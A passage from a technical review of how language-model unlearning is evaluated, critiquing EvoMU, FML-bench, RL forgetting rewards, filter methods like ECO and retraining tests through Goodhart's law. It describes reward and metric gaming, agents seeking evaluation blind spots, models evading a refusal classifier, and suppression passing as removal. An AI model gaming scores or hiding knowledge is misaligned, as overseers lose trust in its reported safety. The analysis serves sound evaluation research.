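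On the forget set, the search went well past real forgetting. One minus ROUGE-L is 1.00 for EvoMU and 0.61 for the reference model. A ROUGE-L of zero suggests that EvoMU's model no longer gives normal answers to these questions. Batorski and Swoboda report the reference model's figures in the same table but describe EvoMU's result as near-saturated forgetting. Their TOFU measures leave out forget quality, which would have penalized the overshoot.

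The selection score ranks the reference model below all four unlearning methods in the table. If the search had produced a model identical to the reference model, it would have rejected that model and chosen gradient difference instead.

Results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. Batorski and Swoboda applied the loss found on TOFU-5% to them unchanged, and the last column of the next table shows the results. All figures except privacy leakage are out of 100.

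| Benchmark and measure | Reference | SimNPO | EvoMU | TOFU-5% loss reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news: verbatim memory | 20.8 | 2.3 | 18.6 | 42.2 |
| MUSE news: knowledge memory | 33.3 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 64.2 |
| MUSE news: privacy leakage | 0% | 72.9% | 4.4% | −99.8% |
| MUSE news: retain score | 53.8 | 39.7 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| MUSE books: verbatim memory | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| MUSE books: knowledge memory | 28.9 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 28.2 |
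| MUSE books: privacy leakage | 0% | −19.8% | −27.3% | −52.7% |
| MUSE books: retain score | 74.5 | 48.3 | 53.6 | 46.8 |
| WMDP: biology accuracy | – | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| WMDP: MMLU | – | 44 | 53 | 62 |

On the news articles, EvoMU's verbatim memory score was close to the reference model's, and its privacy leakage was within the 5% that MUSE accepts. However, the model could still answer many questions about the articles it was supposed to forget, more than it could after SimNPO. On the Harry Potter books, the search overshot again, and both memory scores were well below the reference model's.

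On WMDP, accuracy on the biology questions fell to the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 65% to 53%. This result is better than those of the other methods in the comparison, but the comparison leaves out RMU. CUT, a close relative of RMU, lowered MMLU accuracy far less in a different model. A bigger problem is that the forget set, according to the appendix, consisted of the same WMDP biology questions that were used to measure forgetting. A model can reach the guessing level of 25% on those questions by learning to avoid particular answers to them, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other questions on the same biology.

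The reused loss did reasonably well on WMDP and on TOFU with 10% of the authors, which Batorski and Swoboda take as evidence against overfitting to one benchmark. It had almost no effect on the MUSE news articles, where privacy leakage was −99.8%, about the same as for a model that has unlearned nothing. They attribute this to MUSE, unlike the other benchmarks, requiring the model to forget long passages. The formulas suggest a simpler reason why the loss transferred to WMDP.

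### What the winning losses are

Written in the notation of the basic methods, with $\log \pi$ now standing for the average per token and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the loss that won on TOFU-5% is

$$1.2\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big]$$

The WMDP winner is the same formula with 1.5 in place of 1.2. Training changes the weights $\theta$ by following the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it changes fastest. The starting model doesn't change during training, so both terms with $\pi_0$ are constants and their gradient is zero. What remains is

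$$1.2\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This is the gradient of the gradient difference loss, a method that predates the search. In the form given earlier, with a weight $\lambda$ on the retain set, the two winners correspond to $\lambda \approx 0.83$ and $\lambda \approx 0.67$. Batorski and Swoboda attribute the WMDP loss's success partly to its comparison with the starting model, which they say keeps the unlearned model from drifting. The comparison can't do that, because it only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect training.

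The first of the ten starting candidates printed in the paper is gradient difference with a forget weight of 0.7 and one epoch of training. The third replaces the forget term with the smaller of that term and zero. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this changes nothing, and the candidate is gradient difference with a weight of 0.8. One of the losses from the repeated searches reduces to gradient difference in the same way, with equal weights. Much of the apparent variety in the candidates is therefore only in how they are written.

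The three other winners do differ from gradient difference by varying amounts. The five losses apply the following weights during training, where $r$ is an answer's per-token probability under the current model divided by its per-token probability under the starting model.

| Benchmark | Weight on forget set | Weight on retain set | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-5% | 1.2 | 1 | 7 epochs |
| WMDP | 1.5 | 1 | 300 steps |
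| MUSE books | 0.7 | 1, or 1.3 for text that has become less likely than it was at the start | 8 epochs |
| MUSE news | 0.35, or 0 above a cap | 0.35, or 0 above a cap | 8 epochs |
| TOFU-10% | $r$ | $0.6\,r$ | 8 epochs |

The books loss adds a useful safeguard by putting more weight on the retain set only where the model is getting worse. The cap in the news loss is odd because it switches off training for the pairs that most need it, those in which the forget text is much more likely than the retain text. Batorski and Swoboda say the cap prevents extreme gradients, but the weight in a plain difference of log-probabilities stays constant however large the difference becomes.

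The TOFU-10% loss is the most interesting. As a forgotten answer becomes unlikely, $r$ approaches zero, and so does the loss's push to make the answer even less likely. The "1 +" in NPO has the same effect. The search thus found NPO's central idea in a different, shorter formula, a small but real discovery for a model of this size.

### Tuning or discovery

To address the possible objection that EvoMU merely tunes existing methods, Batorski and Swoboda ran SimNPO on TOFU-10% with 48 combinations of learning rate, training length and other settings. They concluded that even the best runs scored substantially lower than EvoMU.

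This control covers only SimNPO. When the winner is gradient difference, it should be compared with a carefully tuned gradient difference, which the paper doesn't include. The same method appears twice in the TOFU-5% table, with a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.42 under its own name and 0.90 as EvoMU. Since the form of the loss is the same, the weights, training length, learning rate or use of LoRA must account for the difference. Training length matters, because EvoMU's retain-set ROUGE-L dropped from 0.90 to 0.66 when every candidate had to train for ten epochs. Model utility fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, which Batorski and Swoboda read as a sign that the shape of the loss matters more than the length of training, but that reading doesn't hold for a loss shaped like gradient difference.

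The SimNPO runs also support a different conclusion from the one they draw. In the main TOFU-10% table, SimNPO has a utility of 0.56, against 0.58 for EvoMU. A run with the same settings but ten epochs instead of five also reaches 0.58, with slightly more forgetting. A run with a lower learning rate is even closer to what a developer should want:

| TOFU-10% | 1 − ROUGE-L | 1 − probability | ROUGE-L on retain set | Model utility |
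|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| SimNPO, lower learning rate | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| EvoMU | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The tuned SimNPO model nearly matches the reference model in all four columns. Its selection score is still lower than EvoMU's, 0.68 to 0.78, only because EvoMU overshoots the reference values and the score counts that as better. Matching four averages doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, but a search that ranked candidates by how closely they match the reference model would have put SimNPO above EvoMU.

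The search was still useful because it found good settings for an old method without human help and rejected bad ideas, including some proposed losses that made the forbidden answers more likely. But much of the gain on TOFU-5% didn't require evolution. When Batorski and Swoboda drew up to 50 losses from the language model and kept the best, the result matched the best published methods, although the full search did better.

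### EvoMU's relearning check

Batorski and Swoboda also tested whether further training brings back the forgotten biology. They took the WMDP models unlearned with EvoMU, NPO and SimNPO and trained each on a random 20% of the forget set for 1,000 steps, measuring accuracy on the biology questions as they trained. The NPO and SimNPO models recovered quickly. The EvoMU model's accuracy stayed almost flat for roughly 800 steps, then recovered, and all three models ended at similar levels. They conclude that EvoMU forgets more thoroughly.

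The delay is evidence that EvoMU's model is harder to retrain under these conditions, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A model can resist retraining even with its knowledge intact, because unlearning pushed the right answers to extremely low probabilities and further training needs many steps to raise them enough to change the model's choices. The retraining also used a low learning rate, 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the unlearning. Somebody trying to recover the knowledge would try higher rates, which might bring the number of steps well below 800.

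The eventual recovery is just as hard to interpret. The retraining questions belong to the set that measures accuracy, so some of the rise comes from teaching the model the answers again. Some may come from reminding it how to answer multiple-choice questions. Unlike the Porto example, the experiment has no reference model given the same extra training and no score based only on facts that the retraining didn't touch.

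### FML-bench and the size of a gain

EvoMU uses one fixed search procedure, and its score leaves out the reference model. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI research agents on a score that includes it. Autoresearch uses plain hill-climbing. The AI Scientist v1 writes a batch of ideas and tries each separately. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of experiments and extends the best one so far. AIDE and AIRA also search trees, and OpenEvolve evolves a population of programs. All six agents used GPT-5.4, with 100 steps for each of 18 research tasks and three attempts per task.

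The unlearning task starts from gradient ascent on TOFU, with a model of about a billion weights. The agents had to raise forget quality, the p-value from the comparison with the reference model. They could edit only certain files, which excluded the evaluation code, so they couldn't improve their results by altering the test.

Gradient ascent gives a p-value so small that Zou and colleagues work with $-\log_{10} p$ instead. For the baseline this is 166.80, and lower is better, with 0 as the ideal. To compare tasks, they divide each improvement by the distance between the best and worst possible values. Since $-\log_{10} p$ has no natural worst value, they use the baseline as the worst, and an agent that ends at $x$ gets a normalized gain of

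$$\frac{166.80 - x}{166.80}$$

By this measure, the agents made much larger gains on unlearning than on any other task. Their average gains on unlearning ranged from 0.794 to 0.968, while the highest average any agent reached on another task was 0.575. Reversing the formula for a gain of 0.968 gives $x = 166.80 \times 0.032 \approx 5.3$, which is a p-value of about 10⁻⁵·³, or 0.000005. This is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test still clearly distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference model.

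| Agent | Average gain | p-value | Best attempt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.968 | 10⁻⁵·³ | 0.971 | 10⁻⁴·⁸ |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.944 | 10⁻⁹·³ | 0.962 | 10⁻⁶·³ |
| AIRA | 0.921 | 10⁻¹³·² | 0.973 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ |
| Autoresearch | 0.896 | 10⁻¹⁷·³ | 0.973 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ |
| AIDE | 0.831 | 10⁻²⁸·² | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.794 | 10⁻³⁴·⁴ | 0.839 | 10⁻²⁶·⁹ |

A gain has to reach about 0.992 before the p-value passes 0.05. Only AIDE's best attempt did so, and only just.

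The normalization inflates the gain in two ways. It measures progress from the crudest standard method, which leaves a nearly maximal distance to cover, and it measures that distance in powers of ten. Going from 10⁻¹⁶⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ adds 0.90 to the score, although both values mean that the two models are plainly different, while going from 0.05 to 1 adds less than 0.01. The gain is smaller when measured by the largest gap between the two curves. A p-value as small as the baseline's is possible only with TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions. With that many questions, the baseline corresponds to a gap of about 0.9, the best average result to about 0.18, and the 0.05 threshold to just under 0.1. The agent with the best average result therefore closed about four fifths of the gap, a substantial improvement but not the near-perfect result that 0.968 suggests.

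The same numbers feed into a second statistic, "opportunity density", with which Zou and colleagues estimate how easily an agent can find improvements. For every step that beats the baseline, they add up the normalized gains and divide by the sum of how far the code has moved from the original, as a fraction of the farthest the agent ever went:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{gain}_k}{\sum_k d_k / d_{\max}}$$

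Unlearning has by far the highest density, 1.207. The next highest, a task on defending image classifiers against poisoned data, has 0.573, and the lowest of the 18 tasks has 0.025. But each gain is measured from the original baseline, not from the previous step. Once an agent replaces gradient ascent with anything sensible, every later step that doesn't undo the change adds a large gain, even if it improves nothing further. The high density therefore shows mainly that gradient ascent is easy to beat.

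Across 18 tasks, Zou and colleagues found that hill-climbing works best where improvements are dense and broader searches work best where they are rare. Unlearning had the densest improvements of any task, but Autoresearch, the hill-climber, came fourth of six agents on it. The AI Scientist v1 came first, although it tied for last across all the tasks. Three attempts per agent are too few to rank search strategies on a single task, particularly given how much AIDE's results varied.

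It is also unclear how much the agents' methods reduce general ability. The agents are prompted to improve the p-value "while preserving model utility on the retain set", but the gain is calculated from the p-value alone. For a related privacy task, Zou and colleagues require accuracy to stay within 1% of the baseline. They give no such threshold for unlearning and report no utility results for it. An agent could therefore have raised its p-value while also damaging the model's knowledge of other authors, and readers couldn't tell from the published gains.

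### Using a score as a training reward

EvoMU and the FML-bench agents search over methods. Reinforcement learning similarly optimizes the model itself, by making answers that earn a high reward more likely. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used reinforcement learning to show how differently models can behave while their forget scores all improve.

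The experiments used RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous real people, and targeted ten of them, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

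They compared four rewards. A "word list" reward gives 1 to an answer that contains none of a fixed list of words connected with the person, and 0 otherwise. An "anti-refusal" reward uses the same list but is higher when an automatic classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal. A "rubric" reward uses a language model that gives full marks only to a useful answer on the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person. For example, an answer to a question about Bruce Lee's fighting style should discuss martial arts in general. A "refusal" reward, included for contrast, rewards answers that the classifier considers refusals.

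Balbastre and colleagues then had a different language model judge the answers to questions withheld from training. These are the median results over the ten people for a model with 3 billion weights. The categories can overlap, and an answer that changes the subject counts as avoidance even if it is useful.

| Reward | Answers that reveal facts about the person | Useful answers on the broader topic | Refusal or avoidance |
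|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| Anti-refusal | 45% | 95% | 33% |
| Rubric | 2% | 98% | 83% |
| Refusal | 0% | 7% | 100% |

RWKU's forget score, where lower is better, improved under all four rewards. It fell by 0.32 with the word list, 0.26 with the refusal reward and 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward. A search that selected on this score would therefore have ranked the word list above the refusal reward, even though the word-list model still revealed facts in a third of its answers and the refusing model revealed them in almost none.

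The word list also produced different behaviour in models of different sizes. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, mostly refused or avoided the question, since a refusal contains no forbidden words. The largest, with 7 billion, avoided the listed words but still revealed facts about the person in half of its answers.

Models also found gaps in the refusal classifier. Under the anti-refusal reward, one model answered a question about Marx with several paragraphs on its duty to follow the law and respect ethical boundaries. This was effectively a refusal, but the classifier did not label it as one. Under the refusal reward, a model asked about Marlon Brando's acting replied only "This method is transformative", which the classifier labeled a refusal.

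The rubric reward performed best, but the test somewhat favours it. Although different systems judged the model in training and testing, their instructions define a leak and a useful answer in similar terms. One highly rewarded answer about martial arts was generic and contained doubtful film history. Balbastre and colleagues also tested only behaviour, always taking the model's most likely answer, and didn't try to restore the facts by retraining. The model may therefore know as much about Bruce Lee as before, even if it talks about martial arts whenever he comes up.

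Even a well-designed reward can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. When all eight answers reveal facts about the person, they all earn the same reward, the differences from the average are zero, and the model learns nothing. This happened often with larger models. Starting from the ordinary chat model, the rubric reward had a usable effect for five of the ten people at the smallest size, for one at 3 billion weights and for none at 7 billion. Balbastre and colleagues first trained the model briefly on example answers about the broader topic, and the rubric then worked at every size. The brief training hadn't produced the forgetting by itself, since the 7-billion-weight model still revealed facts in 98% of its answers at that stage.

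## How a search can raise the score without removing anything

A search returns the candidate with the highest score, whatever made the score high. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal once somebody selects on it. In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus random error, so selecting for high values also selects for errors that raise them. In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at extreme values. In the causal variant, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them more. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. Several variants can occur in the same search, but they leave different signs and need different remedies.

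### Selection on noise

Two training runs with the same loss give slightly different scores by chance. Suppose that 65 candidates are equally good and that their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The top scorer will look, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations better than it is. This is the regressional variant. The overestimate grows slowly with the length of the search, reaching about 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates.

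EvoMU reports the best of 65 losses, scored on the same benchmark used to select it. Its utility on TOFU-5% is 0.65, against 0.62 for the original model. Across the five searches that Batorski and Swoboda ran with different seeds, utility had a standard deviation of 0.014. If a single loss varied that much between training runs, luck alone could raise the best of 65 by about 0.03, which is EvoMU's entire lead over the original model. This is a rough upper estimate, since the candidates weren't equally good and the search also ranked them on forgetting. Luck of this size can't explain EvoMU's lead over NPO and SimNPO, which scored 0.57 and 0.58.

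The estimate of 2.3 standard deviations also assumes that the noise is independent across candidates. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in Orcetra, their own program for finding models for tabular data. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best. The bias reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of the usual bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates with standard error $\sigma$. All the candidates used the same test data, so an easy set of test examples raised all their scores together and had little effect on which one won. Unlearning candidates share their test questions too, so that part of the noise should mostly cancel, but the noise from the randomness of each training run does not.

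A small test and a flexible method make the problem much worse. In an experiment from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used the results of six AI models on 107 computer-use tasks to choose 32 tasks and a formula for predicting a model's full score from those 32. Over 34 candidates, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

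There is also evidence that agents often overfit very little. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents search for good models on eight machine-learning tasks. They gave a second agent only the training data and a description of the winning method, as short as 32 tokens, and it largely matched the first agent's results. But when they gave agents access to the validation data (used to choose between candidates) and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These advantages disappeared when a second agent worked from a short description.

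By this reasoning, EvoMU's losses are hard to overfit, because a one-line formula is too short to contain the answers to particular questions. On WMDP, however, the model was trained on the same questions used to measure its forgetting, so details of the test could enter the weights through the training data rather than the formula.

If a search selected its winner on noise, the winner's advantage shrinks when it is retrained with new seeds and scored on fresh questions. The search must not see those fresh scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an automated research system that chose the candidate with the best validation results 78.5% of the time. When the researchers reversed the test results so that this candidate had the worst test score, the system chose it only 43.5% of the time, which suggests that the test results influenced its choice. Reusing validation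 data can hurt a search even when the test results stay hidden. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments with agents in machine-learning competitions, choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Pushing past the reference model

A falling ROUGE-L score on the forget set stops being a sign of forgetting once it drops below the reference model's score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal effect a change in regime, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. EvoMU's overshoot on TOFU is an example, and such an overshoot is easy to miss if the results table marks the lowest score as the best.

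*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens with reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

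They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept improving. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and the original answers, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed

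$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises with the proxy score along a straight line with slope

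$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The slope is less than one, so the true score improves less than the proxy score, but more optimization never lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the true score mainly to the extremal variant. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects, and warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models.

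*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies and more training data allow more optimization before the gold reward falls, but the benefit of more data grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the highest gold reward a search can reach grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%.

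Unlike best-of-$n$ sampling, an unlearning search optimizes twice. Each candidate is first trained for many steps to make the forget-set answers less likely, and the search then selects among the candidates. Even a short search can therefore start past the peak.

### Exploiting a blind spot

Some methods achieve good forget scores without changing any of the model's weights. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, a form of the causal variant of Goodhart's law in which someone sets the measure directly without changing the goal it is meant to track.

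Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest versions in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. On a benchmark for forgetting the Harry Potter books, they told the model before each question to answer as if it had never known the series. This halved Llama-2-7B's score for familiarity with the books, but also cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

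On TOFU, such an instruction had no effect, but filters worked well. When GPT-4 checked each answer for the names of the 20 authors to be forgotten, it blocked 92.2% of the answers about them, and the system still answered 99.5% of the retain questions correctly. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal would fail TOFU's comparison with the reference model, since that model invents an answer instead of refusing.

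*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, ECO, that also passes that comparison. A small classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns the forgotten topic. If it does, the program alters the embeddings of the prompt's tokens before they enter the model. Changing the first number in each embedding is enough. The program tunes the size of the change until the scores match those expected of a model that never saw the data. It leaves all other prompts unchanged.

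On TOFU, one version of ECO had a forget quality close to 1 for all three forget sets and lost no model utility. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP and MMLU for Zephyr-7B. SSD is an older method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set. The filter is from Thaker and colleagues, who used Llama-2-7B to screen each question and told the main model to answer incorrectly if the question failed the screen. Their unfiltered model scored within three points of the table's first row in every column.

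| Method | Changes weights | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| SSD | yes | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| RMU | yes | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Filter | no | 47.5 | 35.3 | 37.4 | 56.6 |
| ECO | no | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

ECO has the best figure in every column, and it worked equally well on much larger models. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, with 236 billion weights, biology accuracy fell from 76.5% to 23.2% and MMLU stayed at 74.7%. But anyone who removes the classifier has the original model back. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that they assume users can only send prompts to the model and that they aim to match the reference model's outputs, not its weights.

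Researchers trying to score well on the benchmark arrive at such methods without automated search. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which compares research ideas from people and language models after both were carried out, includes a project that achieved "unlearning" with four GPT-4 sessions given different instructions. It scored between 24.6% and 27.2% on the three WMDP subjects and 58.4% on MMLU, and did better than RMU on all four tests.

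EvoMU could not have proposed a filter, because its candidates are loss functions for training the weights. But training can make a model act like a filter, recognizing the forbidden topic and spoiling the answer. Thaker, Hu and colleagues found signs of this in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) by making a small change to MMLU. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning. The right answer was still there, so if a model had only lost some knowledge of dangerous biology, its accuracy should have fallen about as much as the original's. The original model's accuracy fell by 12 points, and that of the model trained with RMU fell by 27, to near guessing. On college biology, the drops were 2 and 20 points. A version of RMU with extra training to make it robust did worse than guessing in every category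 they tested.

They also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be retained. The reference model invents an answer to the first and answers the second correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors often refused both. ECO often did the same, and in one case it answered both correctly, including the one whose answer it was supposed to hide. Gradient ascent was much more stable, although its answers about the retained authors were worse to begin with.

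Thaker, Hu and colleagues found another weakness in ECO's results on WMDP. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college" in that line. Many MMLU subjects have the word in their names, but the WMDP subjects don't. Without the line, the classifier's accuracy was 37%, worse than chance. They also say that a properly trained classifier could still do reasonably well, so the flaw was in this classifier and not in the general approach.

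The sign of a blind spot is therefore a result that changes when somebody rewords, combines or reformats the questions in ways that shouldn't matter. This check matters for most of the field, because 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker, Hu and colleagues surveyed relied on separate sets of forget and retain questions.

An agent that writes its own code can deliberately look for blind spots in the evaluation, which introduces the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. An AI agent told to raise a forget score has a similar incentive, and preventing it from editing the evaluation code blocks only the most obvious way to raise the score without removing knowledge.

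### Hiding costs less than removing

The retain score can lead a search to favour suppression even if no candidate exploits a flaw in the forget score. Suppose one candidate removes the knowledge and another hides it, and both have a forget score of 0.95. Removal has damaged some related knowledge, so the first candidate has a retain score of 0.58, while the second has 0.62. EvoMU's formula averages the two scores, which gives the first candidate 0.765 and the second 0.785, so the search keeps the one that hides the knowledge. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the measure has another cause besides the goal, and selection favours candidates that are strong on that other cause.

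To test how far the damage spreads, Liu and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn the economics, law and physics questions in MMLU while trying to keep its knowledge of three closely related subjects.

| Method | Econometrics | Jurisprudence | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4 | 74.1 | 34.6 |
| RMU | 41.2 | 37.0 | 29.2 |
| ECO | 47.4 | 74.1 | 34.6 |

Both methods brought scores on the forgotten subjects close to the level of guessing. RMU scrambles activations and probably doesn't remove much, so its losses show the damage done by altering the weights, which is not necessarily the damage that removal would do. ECO's figures are still suspicious, because a model that had never read any law would hardly do as well on jurisprudence as one that had. Thaker, Hu and colleagues point out that effective unlearning should lower some retain scores when the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps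 with the knowledge to be retained.

The sign here is a retain score that doesn't move at all, even on the subjects closest to the forgotten one. This is only informative where the subjects overlap. TOFU's fictional authors share few facts, and the reference model has the same utility as the original, so real removal would also leave the retain score unchanged.

### How many of the winners remove anything

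Suppose that 5% of the candidate methods in a search remove the knowledge and 95% suppress it. (The true share is unknown, and 5% may be generous, since the survey by Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.) If both kinds pass the forget and retain scores equally often, 5% of the methods that pass remove the knowledge. A longer search finds more methods that pass, but the share stays at 5%.

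Now add a removal test that 90% of removers and 10% of suppressors pass. Among the candidates that pass, the share of removers is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 32\%$$

After a fairly good test, two out of three winners still contain the hidden knowledge. A second test with the same pass rates, and errors independent of the first test's, raises the share of winners that have removed the knowledge to 0.0405 / 0.0500 = 81%. A third such test raises it to about 97%. The odds of removal start at 1 to 19, and each test passed multiplies them by nine.

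How much a second test helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Two tests that both rely on English multiple-choice questions might be fooled by the same trick. If every suppressor that passes the first test also passes the second, while the second still rejects a tenth of the remaining removers, the share of removers is 0.0405 / 0.1355, or 30%, which is slightly lower than with the first test alone. If half of those suppressors pass the second test, the share is 46%. It is therefore better to choose a second test that works differently from the first than to choose one for its accuracy alone.

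The share of removers can also fall during a search. EvoMU selects three times, twice to choose the parents of new candidates and once to choose the winner. Suppose suppressors are twice as likely as removers to survive each selection because they keep more utility, and new candidates are the same kind as their parents. The share of removers then falls from 5% to 2.6%, 1.3% and finally 0.7%.

### When a better score is enough

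Optimization doesn't have to favour suppression, and there is good evidence for this. In the noise-only model of Gao and colleagues, choosing a higher score always improves the expected result. They also found that larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. Bertran and colleagues found that agents under neutral instructions mostly made real progress. A defender of automated search could therefore argue that researchers can fix a misleading score by improving it and continue the search.

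Whether the reply holds depends more on the largest errors in the score than on the average ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, optimizing $M$ does only weak harm. If very large discrepancies are more common than comparably large values of the goal (in the paper, when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of $M$. Because a search selects candidates with high values of $M$, the measure can be accurate for most candidates and still be wrong about the selected ones.

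For unlearning, the condition is that the best suppressor the search can find must score lower than the best remover. WMDP combined with MMLU doesn't meet this condition if filters are allowed, because ECO lowers accuracy on all three hazardous subjects to the level of guessing without lowering the MMLU score, and no remover could do better. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the noise but wouldn't lower ECO's score. Limiting the search to methods that change the weights excludes ECO, but it doesn't exclude a model trained to recognize hazardous questions and suppress the answers itself.

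The condition is easier to meet if the score includes tests that suppressors fail, provided that candidates can't train against those tests. The condition also requires the search to propose some removers. Some candidate always ranks first, even when every candidate hides the knowledge, so the search also needs a minimum standard and should return nothing if no candidate meets it.

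## Testing by retraining on some of the forgotten facts

The most direct way to test whether knowledge has been removed is to try to recover it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then ask it about the others. They call this "retraining on T". It is the held-out-fact retraining test illustrated earlier with the author born in Porto.

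### The procedure

The tester chooses facts that the original model knows and that don't help in guessing one another. The developer applies the unlearning method to all of them. The tester then splits the facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a held-out part, $V$, fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$, and measures its accuracy on $V$.

The developer has to unlearn both $T$ and $V$ because the test works by undoing any effect the method had on both. If the method gave the model a general tendency to avoid such questions, training on $T$ should also weaken that tendency for $V$, so the model answers questions about $V$ correctly again. If the facts are gone, the model relearns $T$ but still has to guess on $V$.

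The accuracy on $V$ needs a floor and a ceiling. With four answer options, guessing gives 25%. The ceiling is the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, since practice with the question format can help that model too. Deeb and Roger report the ratio

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

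This ratio stays above zero even when the knowledge is gone. If the original model scores 80% and an unlearned model scores 25% by guessing every answer, the recovery rate is still 25/80, or 31%.

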